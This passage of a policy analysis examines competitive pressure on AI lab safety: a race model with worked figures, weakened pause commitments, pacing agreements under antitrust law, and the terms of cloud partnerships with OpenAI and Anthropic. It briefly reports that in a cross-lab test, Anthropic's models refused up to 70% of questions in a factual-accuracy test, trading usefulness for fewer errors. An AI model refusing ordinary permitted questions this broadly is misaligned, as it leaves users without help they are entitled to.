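Interviews and contracts cannot show whether a typical engineer at Google feels freer to delay a release than one at OpenAI. A survey of safety climate, meaning how much priority employees think safety gets, could come closer, but none of the studies above is such a survey across the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute sends its questionnaire to companies, which choose who answers it. Some developers may survey their own staff, but outsiders cannot compare the results unless they are published.

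A useful survey would put the same questions to all the firms in the same weeks, and to product engineers and managers as well as safety teams. It would ask about specific events, such as whether respondents had seen a failed test delay a launch in the past year. General questions about whether "safety comes first" can mislead, because people who joined a lab out of concern about AI may judge it more harshly than an outsider would. Researchers could reduce this problem by describing the same situation to every respondent and asking what their managers would do.

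A reliable staff survey would need someone other than the employer to collect the answers, and enough people to reply. Suppose that 60% of a lab's staff feel able to delay a release and 40% do not. Members of the second group may fear that their managers will identify them, so only 30% of them reply, compared with 60% of the first group. The published result will then be that 75% feel able to delay a release, and the lab with the most frightened staff could get one of the best scores.

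A company with thousands of employees can publish survey results by department without exposing anyone, but in a small lab with a safety team of five, colleagues could easily guess who had complained. Researchers could protect respondents by combining answers from several years or from several small labs, but the first would hide a sudden change and the second would hide a single lab that was doing badly.

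## How does competition put pressure on safety?

Employees in these studies often blamed deadlines for cutting safety work short, and competition is one reason for the deadlines. A lab that tests a model for an extra month may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If every lab expects the others to hurry, they may all test less than any of them wanted.

Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when competition puts pressure on safety. Later work most often starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

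### The race model

In one model of this competition, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

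Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but the team chasing it limits how careful it can be. If Δ is the gap in capability between them and s is the leader's safety level, the chaser can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the chaser, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These values are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose a safety level above Δ/e, the chaser would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

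Suppose there are two teams and the enmity between them, e, is 0.5. If the leader is ahead by 0.4, its safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The last two rows of the table also change the enmity.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
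| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The leader minds losing as much in the first row as in the second, and only the size of its lead differs. If the model is roughly right, a careless release may be as much a sign of a close race as of a careless company.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information about capabilities. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster with two teams is 50% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67% when all teams know every team's capability. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. AI developers know a lot about how close they are to one another, because they publish benchmark results with almost every release.

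The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and share a market. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, though in practice they may also make a product more reliable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster affects all firms equally. A developer that could escape most of the cost of an accident, as a judgment-proof firm can, would have even less reason to be careful.

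*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which firms keep racing however large the shared loss from a catastrophe would be. A firm that waits still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes it, and also loses the race.

### Rivals with different finances

Armstrong and his colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but a company with other income may mind losing less than one that has to raise money. The calculation above still works if the two teams' enmities differ. In that case, the leader's safety depends on the chaser's enmity rather than the leader's own, because the leader only has to worry about whether the chaser will be tempted to overtake.

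Suppose a large firm leads by 0.2, and the chaser is a lab with an enmity of 0.8 because it will run out of money unless it wins. The large firm's safety level will be 0.25. If the lab leads by the same margin and the large firm is the chaser, with an enmity of 0.4, the lab's safety level will be 0.5. A rich company can therefore behave recklessly because its rival is desperate. A large firm may also mind losing as much as any start-up, for example if it expects AI to replace its search engine.

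*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them compete. In this model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small. If developers differ in productivity, subsidising the more productive one is often better for overall safety than subsidising the others. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes everyone less safe.

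Advertising income in effect subsidizes Google's and Meta's AI units. Neither company has used it to build a lead that rivals can't close, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enormous sums from investors. The large firms' money may therefore have intensified the race more than it has eased the pressure on safety.

A company that has to raise money may also face a closer deadline than its rivals. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers that follow safety procedures use more resources and move more slowly than those that ignore them. When few steps remain before one developer dominates the market, those that ignore safety tend to win. A lab that must impress investors within six months may act as if few steps remain, even if the technology still has years to go.

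### When the careful firm is behind

In the race model, a careful team has no direct effect on the chance of disaster if it loses. Safety-minded labs use similar reasoning to justify staying at the frontier, since they expect to have little influence over the technology if others build it first. This argument is convenient for them because, if it is right, they have a duty to keep up with their rivals.

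But a firm that is behind can reduce the danger by promising to maintain a minimum level of safety. With a narrow lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 80%. If the chaser promises never to let its safety level fall below 0.7, and the leader believes it, the leader can raise its own level from 0.2 to 0.8 without being overtaken. The chance of disaster then falls to 20%. This works only if no third team is ready to undercut them both and the chaser keeps its promise even while it is losing.

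In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined when firms would make and keep promises about safety. They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from restraint but each firm may be tempted to leave it to others. Cooperation is more rational for a firm when it trusts the others to cooperate, when they would all gain a lot from cooperating, and when they would all suffer badly if nobody did. It is also more rational when a firm loses little by being careful while others are not, and gains little by cutting corners while others are careful.

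By this account, Alphabet should find it easier to move first than a lab that is short of cash, because Alphabet has other income. Outside inspection could help both by giving each a reason to trust the other.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Real developers' closest equivalent to the chaser's promise in the example is a pause commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each made one in some form and have since revised it. The table compares the earlier texts with later versions.

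| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if its models outrun its safeguards | February 2026: no general promise to pause; a pause depends on having a significant lead |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model whose risk remains "critical" after safeguards | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
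| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or release on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards are not ready | February 2025: may adopt its safeguards only if other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, if it cannot reduce the risk | Since revised; outside reviewers judged the commitment weaker |

Anthropic had begun to qualify its promise before 2026. A footnote in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 went much further, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Jared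 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors pressed ahead.

Under its clause, OpenAI would relax its safeguards only after confirming that the risks had changed and announcing the adjustment publicly, and it would still keep them stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind reasoned that its safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant developers had similar ones. Meta's earlier text depended on rivals less obviously, because Meta's model would not "uniquely" enable harm if a competitor's model already offered the same dangerous help. That is defensible, since withholding what criminals can get elsewhere prevents little harm, but it allows the least careful developer to set the standard.

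The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, several of whom have serious concerns about advanced AI, accused the four companies of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Competitor-contingent commitments let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has been careless. Each company decides for itself whether that has happened, usually without seeing the rival's safeguards. If several companies have such clauses, all the others could be free to relax their safeguards after a single lapse by one of them.

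Anthropic's promise to pause only if it has a significant lead applies when competitive pressure is weakest. In the race model, a team with a wide lead already has room to be careful, and the danger is greatest when the lead is narrow. Anthropic could reasonably reply that nobody would have believed a promise to stop while rivals overtook it, and that an honest weak promise is better than a strong one it would break. But it would then be conceding that competition had limited its promise from the start.

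Large firms and stand-alone labs both made these changes, so the changes do not show that either group is more careful. Weaker promises also do not always mean less careful conduct, since OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026.

### Less time for testing

Competition may also shorten safety testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. People familiar with the work blamed the shorter testing on pressure to release quickly and keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

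A shorter test isn't necessarily worse. Automated tests can cover in a night what took people weeks, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less testing. But the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that some dangers emerge only after people have learned how to use a model, and automation may not speed up that learning. The report concerned one company and relied largely on unnamed sources, so it cannot show whether Google or Meta cut their tests by more or less.

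### When competition rewards safety

Customers sometimes prefer a careful developer. A bank that uses a model to manage customer records has good reason to pay for reliability, and interviewees in Wang and colleagues' study named customer demands as one reason companies took responsible AI work seriously. Anthropic, which comes first in both detailed safety ratings, was also winning the commercial race by September 2026, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Its success shows that a company can have a reputation for safety and still do well, but not that safety attracted its customers, who may simply have liked its models.

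Recruits may reward safety too. Researchers who can choose between several rich employers may prefer one that takes the dangers seriously, and a lab that loses them loses technical skill as well as concern for safety. But recruits, like customers, can reward only the safety work they can see.

Companies have also copied one another. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By 2025, 12 developers had frameworks that SaferAI could grade. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". But exceptions to the frameworks spread in a similar order. Anthropic added a footnote in October 2024, Google DeepMind a clause in February 2025 and OpenAI a clause that April. Nobody has shown that the companies copied these exceptions, but a company can defend an exception more easily when a rival already has one.

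In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the models' safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 did well. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. Each company gave a direct competitor the chance to publish embarrassing results. The models were already on sale, so the testing didn't delay any launches and did little to slow either company down.

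### Amodei's call to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies warned in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development without stopping it in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate.

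*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, summarizes a three-step proposal. First, independent evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do inside large banks. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common limits. For instance, a model that could break into software at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could continue. Developers might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. The last step would extend the limits to other countries, including authoritarian ones, with inspections.

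Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Its evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops, and access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. In the terms Askell and her co-authors used, this is a way to build trust, and Anthropic loses little if nobody else joins in. Only the second step would change the race, and no company can take it alone.

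*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. On the same day he told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, calling such a sale "ill-advised" given worries about AI safety. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". International Business Times notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so he had a commercial reason to stay on good terms. Zuckerberg, by contrast, saw no need for a general slowdown.

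Karpf accepts Amodei's claim that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* goes further and argues that the plan would protect established companies from newcomers.

The race model supports both Amodei and his critics. A narrow lead puts the leader under pressure to cut precautions, so a leader that cares about safety would want an agreement. But the same agreement could preserve its lead, so a cynical leader would propose it too. A company that is behind has more to lose from a freeze, which may help explain Zuckerberg's answer, though not Musk's. The details of an agreement would be better evidence of motive than the essay, because a limit that binds the leader first would set Anthropic back, whereas one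 that mainly stops others from catching up would not.

### What competition law allows

An agreement among AI companies to slow development may be illegal under Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn price-fixing and agreements that do nothing but restrict output without weighing the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction of output. An agreement to fund safety research jointly, while each company sets its own timetable, would carry much less legal risk.

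An agreement to limit competition may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In a 1978 case that the firm cites, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and left it to Congress to decide whether competition was harmful.

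AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials appointed by both parties doubt they need one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety was already legal. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

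These officials are right about much useful work. US authorities said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq's article suggests that similar reasoning could cover model flaws, misuse, incidents and defences. A lab could probably warn its rivals about a faulty test environment like the one Irregular supplied. Any company may also decide on its own to slow down. The legal risk grows when competitors discuss release dates, capabilities, training spending or the speed of development, all of which a pacing agreement would have to cover. The law therefore leaves companies free to cooperate on other safety work, but it is an obstacle to agreeing to slow down together.

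Official guidance would not fully protect them either, because private parties can sue. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now known. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. They rely on what the executives said in public. They have no leaked documents and do not claim the safety concerns are fake.

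Amodei had written that some coordination would need government mediation or a waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this sequence proves that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. But companies can discuss safety without agreeing to slow down, and public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of such a deal. In November, a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that decision does not settle whether the companies made an agreement.

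A law that set the pace would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Amodei prefers a law, partly because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Such a law could still favour large developers, since a requirement that costs $50 million a year would hardly affect Alphabet but could close a small lab. Legislators would have to decide whether small labs are weak enough to exempt or close enough to the frontier to set the pace for everyone else.

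## What rights do large platforms gain over their AI partners?

Google competes with Anthropic to sell AI models. It also owns 13.4% of Anthropic, rents it computing power and sells Anthropic's models to Google's cloud customers. Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, and Microsoft has one with OpenAI. These cloud partnerships give stand-alone labs the money and chips to keep up with large firms, but they also give those firms rights over their rivals.

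Outsiders knew few of the terms until the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, demanded contracts and internal documents from the five companies in January 2024. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They studied the three partnerships that seemed largest from public reports, which put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term without naming the companies.

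### What the contracts contained

All three cloud companies held equity or rights to profits, and internal documents confirmed that several of the partnerships also shared revenue. A shareholder gains if the developer becomes more valuable, while a partner with a share of revenue gains from every sale, even if the developer loses money on it. Of these rights, only shares that carry votes give the holder a say in decisions, and according to press reports, Amazon's and Google's shares did not carry them. Some of the companies also recognised that a cloud company might buy its partner outright.

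A cloud company can influence an AI developer without having a vote. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, who could hear the directors' plans. For more than three years, one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI. According to FTC staff, the cloud companies used their consultation rights to very different extents.

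Exclusivity gives a cloud company more direct power over its partner. From 2019, OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. Other terms required "parity" between the cloud company's service and the developer's own. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a much better version for its direct customers.

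Several partnerships also gave the cloud company access to the developer's models, source code or training methods. One cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Cloud companies also received business data, including, in at least one case, customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, which could help a competitor decide which products to copy. One document described the danger of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research.

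The companies shared some of this knowledge through their employees. At least one agreement let engineers spend most of their time working inside the partner company, and one company called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Unlike staff in an acqui-hire, these engineers stayed with their original employer.

In return, the developers got technical help when systems failed and discounts on computing, some much larger than those the cloud companies advertised. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. The cloud companies also sold the developers' models to their existing business customers.

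### Where an invested dollar goes

All three partnerships required the developer to spend money on its investor's cloud, which the FTC staff call "circular spending". Anthropic had reportedly promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, the latter more than Google had invested. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the spending, but documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company put a large spending commitment first on its list of reasons for the partnership.

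Suppose a cloud company invests $1 in a lab, on condition that the lab spends 80 cents of it on the company's cloud. Providing that computing costs the company 50 cents in chips, buildings and electricity.

| Step | Investor's cash | Lab's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Investor buys shares | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Lab pays for computing | +$0.80 | −$0.80 |
| Investor pays to provide the computing | −$0.50 | No change |
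| Result | −$0.70, plus shares | +$0.20, plus computing |

The investor has spent 70 cents on shares priced at a dollar and can report 80 cents of cloud sales. If the lab fails, the shares may become worthless, but the investor still has the computers. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell such computing capacity or use it itself.

The lab can spend 20 cents on whatever it likes, including salaries, outside auditors or a reserve for bad months. It can spend the other 80 cents only on computing from one seller. It can use that computing to train a new model, serve customers or test for dangerous capabilities, but it cannot spend the money with a cheaper cloud provider or on hiring safety researchers. The condition makes no difference if the lab would have bought the same computing from the same company anyway, but it becomes a burden when the lab's plans change.

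Some newer financing never reaches the lab as cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes a loan from Broadcom, a chip company, that covers only the rent an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom for equipment. Each dollar of rent becomes a dollar of debt for Anthropic, normally at 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. After five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 for each dollar of rent.

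### Microsoft and OpenAI after the restructuring

Under the original partnership, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to balance profit against a public purpose. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when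 the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement again. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). The products will still launch first on Microsoft's cloud unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC source who puts the share at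 20%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concludes that the AGI clause is gone. Microsoft's April announcement does not mention the panel, so the panel may still have some role, but the revenue payments no longer depend on its verdict. This is probably an improvement for safety as well as business, because people can judge a model's capabilities more honestly when billions of dollars do not depend on their answer.

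OpenAI had already found other backers. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia as part of a wider funding round.

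These deals make OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, though they give more of OpenAI's suppliers a financial interest in it. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* still put Microsoft's stake at 27% in April 2026. That figure may be slightly high, because new investment usually reduces existing shareholders' percentages.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic after the flotation

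Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest stakes and spending commitments from Anthropic's final prospectus. The table compares them with the figures in the FTC report and the latest terms Microsoft has announced.

| Partnership | Reported investment, January 2025 | Cloud spending promised then | Latest reported stake | Latest spending commitment |
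|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | About 27% | A further $250 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | 14.6%, non-voting | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | 13.4%, non-voting | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

By the time of the public offering, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion of shares it bought alongside the offering. At the offer price, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion.

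Neither company can use its shares to outvote Anthropic's management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), their class of shares generally carries no vote until the holder sells them to an unaffiliated party. The founders' company controls 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the board. Amazon has no director or observer on the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

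Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. If it converted them all, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic. It cannot convert while it owns more than 12%, and it chose not to waive that limit for the flotation. Google has a limit of 14.99%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

The commercial terms probably give both companies more influence than their shares do. Anthropic has to pay the minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computing. It also promised Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. That brings its minimum spending with the three cloud providers to about $276 billion, compared with a reported minimum of $7 billion in January 2025. Microsoft and Nvidia had committed $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively,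 to Anthropic in late 2025 (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic relies on the cloud companies for customers too. Sales through their marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on those sales and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs, or those of rival developers they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Lichtenberg quotes Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry when she chaired the agency, as saying that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

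Having three suppliers gives Anthropic some protection. If Amazon raised its prices or delayed new capacity, Anthropic could send new work to Google or Microsoft. But it could not easily move the spending it has already promised Amazon, because it can cancel their agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it.

### Why Britain did not block the partnerships

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether four AI partnerships counted as mergers. To investigate a deal as a merger, it had to find that one company had gained at least "material influence" over another's policy. The deal also had to be large enough, which usually meant that the target had UK sales above £70 million or that the companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product in the UK.

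| Partnership | Date of decision | Why the CMA did not investigate further |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | The deal was too small on both tests |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Microsoft had not moved from material influence to control |

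The OpenAI case took longest. The CMA opened it in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. It decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. A move from influence to control would have counted as a new merger, but the CMA did not think this had happened, partly because OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. A senior CMA official warned against taking the decision to mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

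All four decisions were about whether the CMA could investigate, so it never ruled on whether the partnerships harmed competition. The Amazon decision would be harder to reach on today's figures, because Anthropic earned $16.3 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, and a share of less than 1% would be enough to exceed £70 million.

### What three partnerships can prove

In their report, the FTC staff list three ways the partnerships might affect competition. Cloud companies might keep scarce chips for their partners. In 2023, one cloud company admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Developers might also find it hard to leave, because they write software for one company's chips. OpenAI was apparently still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their first deal. Finally, the cloud companies might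 use what they learned from their partners to build competing products.

Two of the five commissioners objected to this part. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), the future FTC chairman supported publishing the contract terms but told readers to skip the speculation or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". The study had taken only a year and covered three partnerships, which he thought too little to support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves. He also wanted the FTC to make sure that large firms were not controlling AI developers to weaken competition.

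Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection but thought the findings left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had significant roles in shaping AI markets.

The contract terms are still evidence of what rights the companies held, even though Ferguson is right that the study cannot predict how the partnerships will affect competition. The staff say that such an analysis would need evidence from other companies. The three partnerships are also a poor guide to labs such as Mistral and Cohere, which have less to offer a cloud company and may have to accept worse terms.

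Later events partly support both sides. OpenAI got out of Microsoft's exclusivity 15 months after the report came out, so the contracts did not lock it in as firmly as the staff feared. But Anthropic's spending commitments have grown enormously and now run into the 2030s.

### Terms that affect safety as well as competition

Competition regulators look at prices, choice and whether rivals can get what they need. They did not ask in any of these inquiries whether the partnerships made AI safer, but some of the terms they examined could also affect how carefully a lab tests and releases its models.

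Fixed spending makes delaying a model more expensive. If Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon and Google were spread evenly, they would come to about $2.3 billion a month, or about 60% of its monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The real payments probably rise over time as new data centres open. A delayed model earns nothing, but the lab must still pay for computing capacity. It can reduce the waste by using that capacity for longer safety tests or for customers of its older models.

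Funding conditions could add to the pressure, because a revenue target gives a lab a direct reason to release a product on time. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the targets are because Anthropic blacked them out in its public filing. The $81.3 billion from its flotation should make a missed target easier to withstand.

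Parity terms affect how a lab can release a model. A cautious lab might want to offer a powerful model on its own service first, where it can watch for misuse, and add other services later. The parity term in the FTC staff's findings would have prevented this staged release unless the contract made an exception for safety. The lab could still hold the model back everywhere, but that would cost more than a limited release.

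A licence may let one company continue work that another has stopped. In 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to carry on the work. A decision by OpenAI to withdraw a model because it was dangerous would protect the public only if Microsoft had to withdraw it too. The two companies' October 2025 agreement requires "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI, but the announcement does not define them.

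Shared information could help safety even when it harms competition. A cloud company with advance notice of a launch might spot a danger the lab had missed, and its engineers working inside the lab might hear about failed tests. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat in 2024, it still expected OpenAI to share information at regular meetings that were partly about safety and security. A regulator that restricted such contact to protect competition would need to allow warnings about dangerous models.

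Holyoak suggested studying whether contracts between these companies contain design requirements that restrict what users can say. Contracts could also impose safety requirements. For example, a cloud company could refuse to sell a model until outsiders had tested it. Such a refusal would be expensive for Anthropic, which receives 44% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces, but the cloud company would also lose its fees and some of the value of its shares.

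## Have these partnerships changed safety decisions?

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to check OpenAI's most powerful models before either company released them. Microsoft described it to the British government in October 2023. When a model reached a level of capability that the companies had agreed would trigger a review, staff recorded the risks they had looked for, how they had tested for them and what they had done to reduce them, and the board examined this record. Microsoft said that several models, including GPT-4, had gone through the process.

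### The test in India

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users in India before the board reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times about the test in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that GPT-4 was involved, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version without the board's prior review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports similar testimony at a 2026 trial.

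Microsoft had given a different impression when Bing launched. Its spokesperson told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Both accounts may be true, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 only in August 2022 and Microsoft could have changed models during the tests.

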